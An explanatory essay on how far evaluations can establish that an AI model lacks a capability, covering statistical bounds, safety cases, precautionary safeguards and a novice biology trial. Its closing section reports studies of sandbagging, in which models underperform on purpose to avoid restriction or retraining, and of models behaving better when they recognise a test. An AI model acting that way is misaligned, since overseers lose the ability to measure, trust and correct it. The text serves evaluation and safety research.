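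The rule limits her effort and doesn't prove that no better prompt exists. It also assumes that the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

Her report should let a reader see how hard she tried. It should include:

- the release of the model, the harness, the tools and the token limit;
- every prompt and setting she tried, with its score, and every question she dropped, with the reason;
- the number of runs per question, and how many attempts reached the limit;
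- the excuses she tested and those she didn't;
- the time and money she spent;
- the instructions and practice that people received, if she compares the model with people.

The conclusion should be no broader than the conditions tested. "Reasoning models can't plan" would become "With up to 64,000 tokens and no tools, this release failed to solve River Crossing with three pairs, and neither clearer instructions nor worked examples helped." If someone later finds a prompt that works, the narrower claim will still be accurate, and readers will be able to see what the tester missed.

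## What can be proved about the absence of a capability

Failing to find a prompt that works, even after a thorough search, doesn't prove that none exists. Researchers can still establish two kinds of negative claim quite firmly. One is a theorem that no system of a certain design can solve a certain problem. The other is an upper limit on how often a model succeeds at tasks like those in a test. Both are much narrower than what people usually mean when they say a model can't do something.

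### Limits that follow from a model's design

Some negative claims need no test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example that GPT-2 can't process audio, which we know from its architecture and training data. This conclusion applies only to the model itself, because a product that combined GPT-2 with a speech-to-text program could respond to spoken questions.

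Mathematicians have found less obvious limits on transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. A single forward pass can therefore perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the prompt is.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that any problem a transformer can solve in one pass lies in the class TC⁰, assuming that for an input of n tokens, every number inside the transformer has a precision of about log n bits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with at most a polynomial number of gates and without getting deeper as the input gets longer. A threshold gate checks whether enough of its inputs are 1, and a circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

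Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain the usual method of proof, which is to build a small circuit for each part of a layer and join the circuits together. Since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the combined circuit doesn't grow with the input.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the prompt lists which cups to swap. Following the ball through lists of arbitrary length almost certainly lies outside TC⁰, because the effect of each swap depends on the result of the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal also give solving systems of linear equations and some kinds of planning as examples. But adding and multiplying whole numbers lie within TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't explain why GPT-5 got most multiplications wrong when it reasoned very little.

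The limit moves once the model can write. If it notes the ball's position after every swap, each new step needs only the last position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such steps add, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report results for unlimited steps:

| Intermediate steps for an input of n tokens | What transformers can solve |
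|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and only problems that need very little memory |
| About n | Any task like the cups, where the solver tracks one of a fixed number of states |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can solve |

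The proofs of gains from about n steps and from polynomially many steps assume a slightly modified transformer with idealised attention. In experiments consistent with these proofs, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, found that written steps greatly improved accuracy on inherently serial tasks, such as combining a long series of rearrangements, especially for models with few layers.

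### Why the theorems rarely reach a deployed model

Unlike any test, a theorem of this kind covers every possible setting of the parameters, so further training cannot get around it. Positive results are weaker in this respect, because they show only that some setting would work, and training may never find it. Kolaitis and Sengupta regard relating such theorems to real trained models as a central challenge for the field.

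The negative theorem also has conditions that matter in practice. It applies to inputs that are "large enough", with no size given, so a model might follow the ball through 30 swaps and lose it somewhere beyond that. It rules out only perfect solutions, so a model could still be right most of the time. And for both the cups and the linear equations, it relies on unproved conjectures that nearly all experts believe. Nobody has even shown that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

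Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their assumptions don't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as reasoning models do for thousands of tokens before answering. Some experimental models instead run the text through the same layers repeatedly, which adds steps without generating more text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares these two ways of extending a computation.

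Tools widen the gap further. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) studies a different type of network, with a small fixed memory. A single very simple tool with unlimited storage can give such a network the power of a Turing machine. In the cases the paper analyses, whether the combination gains any power depends only on the tool. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) likewise describes work showing that an agent's computational power depends on the external memory connected to its fixed language model.

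A proof about the limits of one forward pass gives testers a good reason not to demand an immediate answer to a long sequential problem. It doesn't support the claim that a chatbot can't plan when it can run code and reason at length.

### The upper limit after a run of failures

Statistics can say something about a particular deployed model, whatever its design. Suppose the model has a probability p of solving a task drawn at random from some set, and a tester gives it n such tasks independently. It fails one task with probability 1 − p, so it fails all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which a run of n failures would have only a 5% chance:

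(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is roughly 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to bound the risk of complications they haven't yet observed. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the warning that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that there is no risk.

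| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 10% |

A hundred failures without a success are compatible with a success rate of about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 failures without a success. Even at a rate of 0.1%, someone who tried 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

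The 5% is the chance of seeing no successes if the true rate is at the upper limit. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, because that also depends on how likely the ability was before the test. A model that has the ability can still fail every trial by chance. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that at a true rate of 0.5%, about seven tests in a thousand would show no success in 1,000 trials.

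The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and testers can easily violate this assumption. Suppose a model always solves 10% of the tasks in a set and never solves the rest. If a tester gives it 100 different tasks, it will almost certainly solve at least one. If she instead gives it ten tasks ten times each, she has only ten independent trials for a claim about new tasks, and there is a 35% chance that the model can't do any of the ten. She would then record 100 failures and report a limit of 3%, although the true rate is 10%.

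*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) notes that the same bound applies to mistakes after a run of correct answers. If a model gets 2,000 random three-digit sums right, its error rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or about 1,200 of the 810,000 possible pairs. To show that it gets more than 99.9% of them right, a tester needs 2,995 correct answers in a row.

### Planning a test that could show absence

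*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal test for safety evaluations. The tester chooses a threshold p₀, the lowest success rate that would matter. She assumes that the model's success rate is at least p₀ and rejects that hypothesis only if the model succeeds too rarely for it to be plausible. This places the burden of proof on whoever claims that the capability is absent. The test is one-sided because she cares only whether the rate is below the threshold.

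A test has low power if it would probably fail to support a claim even when the claim is true. Here the claim is that the success rate is below p₀. With 50 trials and a threshold of 1%, the test has no power, because even 50 failures leave an upper limit of 5.8% on the success rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Those models may still lack the capabilities, but the tests were too small to show it.

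Economics has the same problem. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, re-examined the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from leading economics journals. Between 37% and 63% of the estimates couldn't rule out an effect large enough for economists to care about. The extent of the problem also varies within AI research. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 claims about smaller, cheaper versions of models, using a margin of two percentage points. Five claims came with too little information to assess. Of the other 11, only one appeared to rest on too small a sample, and that verdict depended on a figure the audit had to estimate.

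A rule that allows no successes can fail to confirm that a model's success rate is below the threshold even when it is. If the threshold is 1% and the model's true rate is 0.5%, the model will fail all of the required 299 trials only about 22% of the time. The tester can avoid this by running more trials and allowing a few successes, but that makes the test expensive.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore also propose a sequential test, which lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Suppose a tester considers a success rate of 0.1% too high and a rate of 0.01% safely low, and accepts a 5% risk of a mistake in either direction. A fixed-length test would take about 6,300 trials and allow at most two successes. In the sequential test, she calculates after every trial how probable the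 results so far would be at each rate, and stops when they are 19 times as probable at one rate as at the other. If the model never succeeds, she can stop after 3,270 trials. A single success would add about 2,560 trials. For a model with a true rate of 0.01%, the sequential test takes roughly 4,200 trials on average, about a third fewer than the fixed-length test.

An evaluator can't save trials by recalculating the ordinary limit until she likes the answer, because repeated checks raise her chance of a false verdict. Suppose the true rate is exactly 0.1%. She declares the capability absent if there are no successes in 2,995 trials. Otherwise she continues to about 4,740 trials and declares it absent if there has been at most one success, then to about 6,300 and allows at most two. Each check alone has a 5% chance of a false verdict, but together they have about a 9% chance.

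Testing many capabilities creates a similar problem. If 20 capabilities are all just at the threshold and she tests each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that she wrongly declares at least one of them absent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so she tests each capability at the 0.25% level. For a threshold of 0.1%, she then needs 5,989 failures in a row for each capability, twice as many as before. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version of the Simes correction, which considers all the results together and is less strict. If she claims only that all 20 are absent, she needs neither correction, because any capability at or above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of being missed by its own test.

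### When the errors sit close together

A bound on the error rate is enough for someone who will use a model on ordinary sums, but not for someone who wants to know that the model follows the rule of addition in every case. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski proved in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (ICML 2026) that, for a broad class of systems, no set of questions of practical size can establish this.

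The proof compares a system that is right on every input with one that is wrong only on a stretch of W neighbouring inputs, starting at an unknown point. A tester who asks T of the N possible questions has at most a T × W / N chance of hitting that stretch. If that chance is at most 1/4, she will see only right answers from either system at least 3/4 of the time. Her records will then be the same for both, so whatever error count she reports will be badly wrong for one of them. If she is equally likely to be testing either system, she will be badly wrong at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of the time.

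For three-digit addition, N, the number of possible questions, is 810,000. A tester who asks 2,000 of them would miss a stretch of 101 wrong answers at least three times in four. For numbers of up to ten digits, a tester who asks a billion questions would usually miss a stretch of 25 billion errors. Those errors are a tiny share of the 10²⁰ pairs, so the result doesn't contradict the bound on the error rate.

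The faulty system resembles someone who adds correctly except on one range of inputs, where they compute "quus" instead. Wu and colleagues show that such a system needs very little machinery, because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. Limiting the size of the system therefore doesn't rule out this fault.

Finite testing can't rule out a narrow ability, just as it can't rule out a narrow fault. A model could fail on almost every input and still succeed on a small group that the tester never tries, such as prompts containing a particular phrase.

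The theorem is limited to circuits of bounded size. Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to transformers but haven't proved that it does. The theorem also assumes that the tester can only ask questions and can't look inside the model. Researchers could look inside the small network that learned clock arithmetic, and they could also check every sum.

Testing also works much better when the answers are connected. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity rules, which depend on whether the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd or even. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if we already know that a system follows some parity rule, 20 random questions will expose a wrong one with more than 99.9999% probability. Evidence about a language model's mechanism can help in a similar way. If a model adds by one method throughout some range, a fault in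 the method should affect many sums, and a modest test would find it. But it is difficult to show that the model always uses that method throughout that range.

### Estimating what a test hasn't turned up

The results of a test can also provide evidence about the results it missed. The same is true when biologists catalogue the species in a forest. Few species are probably left to find if nearly all of them have turned up many times, but there are probably others nobody has seen if many have turned up only once.

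The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 12 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 1,000 runs of a model, there is about a 1.2% chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure.

A related formula estimates how many new kinds will appear if the tester makes t times as many further observations. Let n₁ be the number of kinds seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on. The estimate is

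n₁t − n₂t² + n₃t³ − …

If 12 kinds have been seen once, five twice and two three times, doubling the sample (t = 1) should reveal about 12 − 5 + 2 = 9 new ones. With t = 10, the same formula gives an absurd 1,620. Small chance variations in the counts change the estimate enormously when the tester extrapolates far, so statisticians use smoothed versions of the formula.

Li, Xin and colleagues used such a version in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* to estimate how many theorems language models know. They asked each model 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems, checked the answers against outside sources and counted the different ones. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702. But more of GPT-4o's theorems came up only rarely, so its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 against GPT-3.5's 1,064.

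These totals still depend on the prompt, because the method estimates what more requests of the same kind would produce. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named only 120 theorems, and its estimated total was 201, but it may know more. A model that keeps listing the famous theorems will produce a low estimate, even if it can state and explain hundreds of others when asked about them by name.

Developers may care more about rare harmful behaviour, such as a coding agent deleting a database. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen. The bound remains valid no matter how often the developer checks it or when she decides to stop testing.

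The method works like a series of bets. In every session, a gambler bets that no new kind of failure will appear, at odds that would be fair if the chance of one were 1%. If the true chance is still 1% or more, he can't expect to make money, and he has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying his stake by 20. If he does, the developer can conclude that the chance has fallen below 1%. New failures are common early in testing and would ruin a gambler who started then, so the method divides the stake among gamblers who start at different times.

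On records of real coding sessions, this bound was tighter than a simple Good–Turing bound, even one that is valid only for a single check. The bound requires sessions that resemble those the system will handle after release, or a known way to correct for the difference. The developer also has to recognise failures and decide when two are of the same kind. Even then, a bound of 0.1% per session allows up to a 63% chance of at least one new failure in the next 1,000 sessions.

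### What no bound covers

Every statistical bound describes a model under fixed conditions. A tester could have used a million more questions to measure GPT-5's low score on multiplication with minimal reasoning to within a tenth of a percentage point, but she would have learned nothing about its much higher score with maximal reasoning. Further training or a new tool also changes the conditions, and therefore the rate she measured. *Safety Cases* (2024) makes this point even about GPT-2. GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it's hard to rule out that software later built around a model will make it dangerous.

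Testing a random sample of prompts can limit the share that would work, but it can't show that none would. If a tester draws 100 prompts at random from a large collection and none works, she can say that fewer than about 3% of the collection would work. But people who want a result keep the prompts that help and improve on them, rather than picking at random, so one good prompt in a million may be enough. A serious attempt at elicitation gives better evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that a negative result should come with an explanation of why the evaluation was sufficient, such as evidence that the testers followed best practice against weak elicitation and against sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance.

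The bound also applies only to the set of tasks from which the tester sampled. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that a score of 60% on a standard set of security questions predicts a similar score on other questions from that set, but that real tasks don't come from such a set. Wu and colleagues show that when several settings have nothing in common, the number of questions needed to measure a model's accuracy in all of them grows in proportion to the number of settings, but that the tester needs far fewer when the settings overlap, because many questions can be reused.

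### A template for a negative claim

A defensible negative claim fits this form: "Under [conditions], [release] succeeds at fewer than [threshold] of [tasks], with [confidence], after [efforts to make it succeed]." The example below uses a hypothetical model and invented results. The 5% threshold requires 59 failures in a row for each prompt.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Release | Version 2.1 of the model, as available on 1 September 2026 |
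| Tasks | Adding two random 50-digit numbers, with new numbers in every trial |
| Conditions | Each of 20 listed prompts; immediate answer; no tools or further training |
| Threshold and sample size, chosen in advance | 5% for every prompt; 59 trials each |
| Result | No correct answers in 1,180 trials |
| Bound | Success rate below 5% with every listed prompt, at 95% confidence |
| Efforts to make it succeed | Two people wrote and improved the prompts on separate practice sums, and one of them expected the model to succeed |
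| Outside the claim | Other prompts, written steps, tools, further training, other lengths and later versions |
| What would overturn it | A new random sample on which a listed prompt clearly exceeds 5% |

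## Relying on a negative claim when safety depends on it

Wrongly claiming that a model can't add 50-digit numbers does little harm. But if a developer releases a model on the grounds that it can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and that claim is false, people could die. The second claim is also harder to test, because researchers can't ask volunteers to build the weapon.

### The inability argument

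Engineers in dangerous industries have long had to put this kind of reasoning in writing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues explain how an AI developer could write a safety case. They compare the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, because he is in jail, because he doesn't steal, or because a credible head of security vouches for its safety. The infant corresponds to an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even if every restriction were removed. The jail corresponds to an argument that relies on safeguards.

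*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an inability argument about cyberattacks. The threat is that the model makes a non-expert as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure. Testers can't let the model attack real infrastructure, so they use "capture the flag" exercises instead, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. If the model can't raise a non-expert to an apprentice's score, even after testers have seriously tried to draw out its abilities, the developer concludes that the model doesn't pose this threat.

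The argument has four main links, and each can break:

| Link | What the developer has to show | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | People playing the attacker have found the easiest ways to cause the harm | Real attackers find another way, or governments keep a known method secret |
| Stand-in task | A model that fails the safe task couldn't manage the real one | The developer picks tasks the model happens to do badly, or several weak skills add up to a dangerous one |
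| Elicitation | The model fails even after training on examples of success | Attackers have better examples, or the model could succeed by a method the examples don't cover |
| Margin | The model is far enough from danger that later improvements won't close the gap | New software adds more ability than expected, or someone with a copy trains it further |

When a developer tests a model on a stand-in task to argue that it can't cause some harm, the task should be easier than causing the harm. A model that fails basic questions about a weapon probably can't guide someone through building one, but it might still be dangerous if it has only failed a task harder than the real one. However, a model can pass an easy task long before it could do the harm. The developer then has no inability argument, even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

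Tests can fail to elicit a model's abilities for ordinary reasons. Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models regularly in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments. In October 2024 it disclosed that some of those tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning. The company believed it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

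Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that can't do even those is further from being dangerous than one that fails only the last step. Predicting how long the margin will last is harder. Anthropic's policy had called for a buffer against a sixfold increase in scale, but the company admitted that it couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques.

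Small doubts about each link add up. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the four, independently of the others, she can be only about 66% sure that the whole argument holds. The chance of catastrophe could be lower than 34%, since a model can be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness fails. But Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. To be 99.9% sure of the whole argument, the developer would have to be about 99.975% sure of each link. No current test of a language model comes close to justifying that, so she would need other evidence that the risk is low.

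Reviewers can also overlook a threat that the developer left out of its safety case. After a British military Nimrod aircraft crashed, Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that reviewers would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read both, with independent experts writing the risk case, as in a trial with a prosecution and a defence.

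Even a good inability argument stops holding as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate such arguments as practical and potentially strong, but they expect any model that could automate half of all cognitive work to have some dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and that later ones will need other arguments.

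### Adding safeguards without proof of danger

By 2025 the leading developers were finding it hard to complete the argument that their models couldn't help someone make biological weapons. Under Anthropic's policy, a model needs stronger protections if it reaches a danger threshold, or if the company hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below it. An inconclusive test is therefore a reason for stronger protections.

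When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections because it "could not rule out" that the model needed them, although it hadn't established that the model crossed the threshold for requiring them. That threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some stand-in tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic added filters that check questions and answers for help with biological weapons, and strengthened security against theft of the model. It did rule out the need for the next level of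 protection.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classifies the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it chose this classification as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model could give such help.

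The evidence was mixed. On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the model scored above 63%, the threshold for the top fifth of experts with doctorates, but did not beat the 80% scored by the experts' combined answers. It scored below the median expert at identifying what was wrong with a laboratory procedure. SecureBio, an outside testing group, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Other experts found it still made errors that could set a moderately experienced person back by months.

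OpenAI also gave a reason that didn't depend on any one score. Each recent model had been only a little better than the last, but several small improvements could together cross the threshold. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never see a change large enough to act on. Three weeks later, OpenAI gave almost the same reason, in nearly the same words, for classifying GPT-5's reasoning model as High.

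In 2026 the same kind of doubt arose about cyberattacks, and this time further testing resolved it. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model could, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown security holes and work out how to attack many well-defended systems through them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company significantly strengthened its protections.

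Developers still make negative claims, but with less confidence. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

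### The case for this rule and the case against it

The main argument for the rule is the threshold from the government office example: if missing a real danger would be far worse than taking an unneeded precaution, even a small probability of danger justifies safeguards. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without safeguards. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, calls this kind of precaution essential and recommends it to other developers.

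The rule also gives developers a better incentive to test well. If they had to add safeguards only after someone proved a danger, a developer with weak tests would find nothing and could release the model without protection. Under this rule, weak tests don't rule out the danger, so the developer must keep safeguards in place until better tests do. Anthropic also sees a practical advantage in using protections early, because determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold, and early use lets the company find faults in the protections before it depends on them.

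But false alarms also do harm, mostly to people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose users ask a model ten million biology questions a day, and ten come from someone trying to build a weapon. A filter that blocks 90% of the dangerous questions and 0.1% of the innocent ones would block nine dangerous and about 10,000 innocent questions. These numbers are invented, but any filter for a very rare danger has this problem. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters may occasionally block legitimate questions. The filters also make the model somewhat more expensive to run. The company limits the harm by targeting a narrow range of information and exempting some users it has checked.

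A more basic objection is that "cannot rule out" conveys very little information. It is true of any model if the tests are poor enough. One developer might use the phrase when she thinks the chance of the capability is 2%, and another when she thinks it is 60%. Neither could turn out to be wrong, because both statements are about what the developer doesn't know. If developers use the phrase for every new model, the public will also start to ignore it and may miss a case like Astra. The phrase would be more useful if developers also published their probability estimate and the test result that would have let them rule the capability out.

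The rule also leaves a developer with a negative to prove. Instead of claiming that the model can't help build a weapon, she has to claim that nobody can get past the safeguards to get that help. Clymer and colleagues point out that this claim has the same structure as an inability argument, with its own attackers, tests and margin. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around its filters, and they found a few that might work, which the company then fixed. Outsiders can't always check such claims. OpenAI's framework also requires "High" security for a model like ChatGPT agent. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the launch, calls that standard vague and a claim to have met it "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

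If the new claim turns out to be wrong, the problem is at least easier to correct. A developer who runs a model on her own computers can watch for misuse, fix a filter or withdraw the model, but she can't do these things once people have downloaded copies. The safety case for a model that anyone can download therefore depends much more on the inability argument.

### A laboratory trial with novices

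The doubts about biology in 2025 came mostly from written tests. A more direct approach is to give some novices a model and others only the internet, then compare what they achieve in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and assigned them at random to two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The 77 people in the model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the safety filters. These included Claude Opus 4, which had led Anthropic to add its protections. The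 people who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead, so the trial doesn't show that AI is no help to novices trying to make viruses.

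The result is better read as the range of effects that fit the data. The table gives the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so 1 means no effect and 2 means models double the rate.

| Estimate | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as planned in advance | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, from a later analysis that pooled all five tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
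| A typical single task, from the same later analysis | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The planned analysis is consistent with AI models cutting a novice's chances of success by three-quarters, and also with models raising them from 6.6% to about 17%. The later analysis puts the probability that models help with a typical task at about 85%. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. But other ways of pooling the tasks gave similar overall estimates, and people with models had got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others.

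The trial was too small because the tasks turned out to be harder than anyone expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would take the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. So it would miss an effect of that size 64% of the time. Suppose someone had thought that such an effect and no effect at all were equally likely. A trial with no effect gives a nonsignificant result about 95% of the time, so the lack of significance alone should lower the probability of the effect from 50% only to about 40%:

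0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that Anthropic's precautions were necessary. The trial gives some evidence that the models of mid-2025 helped novices only modestly. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences. High scores on written tests therefore overstated how much a model would help a beginner in the lab.

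The estimate may be too low for a determined attacker, who could practise with the models for much longer than the participants' four hours of training. It may also be too high, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also provides no estimate for 2026 models.

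### A trial that could show a small effect or none

To show that models make little difference, researchers would have to reverse the usual test, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do for a model's own success rate. Before the trial, researchers would choose the smallest benefit that would matter, such as a 1.5-fold rise in success. They would then assume the benefit is at least that large unless the data clearly contradict it.

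The number of people needed depends on the chosen benefit m, as a ratio, and on the success rate p without models. If researchers accept a 5% risk of wrongly dismissing a benefit of that size, and want an 80% chance of reaching their conclusion when models make no difference, each group needs roughly

n = 2 × (1 − p)/p × (2.49 / ln m)².

| Success rate without models | Benefit to rule out | People in each group |
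|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 2 times | about 360 |
| 6.6% | 1.5 times | about 1,060 |
| 50% | 1.5 times | about 75 |

Hong and colleagues had about 75 people in each group, which would have been enough if half of the participants had succeeded without models. Researchers could therefore use far fewer participants by choosing easier tasks or allowing more time. But help with an easy step may not carry over to the difficult ones that stop most novices. And if models do raise success by a factor of 1.4, a trial would need far more people to rule out a factor of 1.5.

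### Models that underperform on purpose

All these tests would mislead us if the model were sandbagging. A model might do this because it has learned that a high score leads developers to restrict or retrain it. Its answers would look like those of a model that lacks the ability, so asking more questions wouldn't help.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 60% chance that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a 35% chance that it has the ability and will show it, and a 5% chance that it has the ability and will hide it. The model then fails 3,000 tasks in a row. These failures practically eliminate the second possibility, but they raise the chance of a hidden ability to 5/65, or about 8%. Another 3,000 failures would not change that figure. The zero-success bound doesn't help here, because a model that always hides the ability fails every trial for the same reason.

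In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Later evidence showed that some could do it in the right circumstances. *Limitations*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, describes experiments that Meinke and colleagues published in 2025. In these experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 deliberately did worse on arithmetic when they had information that a high score would lead developers to remove abilities from them. The researchers supplied that information, so the experiments don't show how often a model would sandbag without it.

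Good scores on other subjects don't rule out deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities. The same textbook reports that van der Weij and colleagues (2024) got models to underperform on such tests while keeping their scores on general benchmarks. The underperformance was hard to detect with standard tests.

Further training is more promising. Training a model on correct answers changes its parameters to make such answers more likely, so a hidden ability should appear quickly. *Limitations* cites work by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which such training greatly reduced the problem. In the example above, suppose that training reveals a hidden ability 80% of the time. If the tester trains the model and still finds nothing, the chance of a hidden ability falls from 8% to about 1.6%, or 1/61.

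The 80% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for an advanced model. Training could fail because the examples show a method that doesn't suit the model, or because there are too few of them. Good examples are scarce for the most dangerous tasks, since few people can supply them. Clymer and colleagues add that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. Goemans and colleagues reply that a model could do so only after a sudden jump in ability, and that steady progress from one model to the next is some evidence against such a jump.

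When training raises the score, the tester has to work out whether it uncovered the ability or taught it. She can give the same training to a model that almost certainly lacks the ability, such as a much smaller one. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the ability to both. The difference matters less for a model that anyone can download, because an attacker could train it the same way.

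A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, and training doesn't help much with this problem. If testers train a model to leak a company's secrets and it does, they have shown that it can learn to leak them, but not that it would have done so without the training. To find out whether it would leak them if it had the chance, testers need situations that the model can't distinguish from real use, or evidence from inside the model. They can also check how it behaves after release, though by then it could do real harm.

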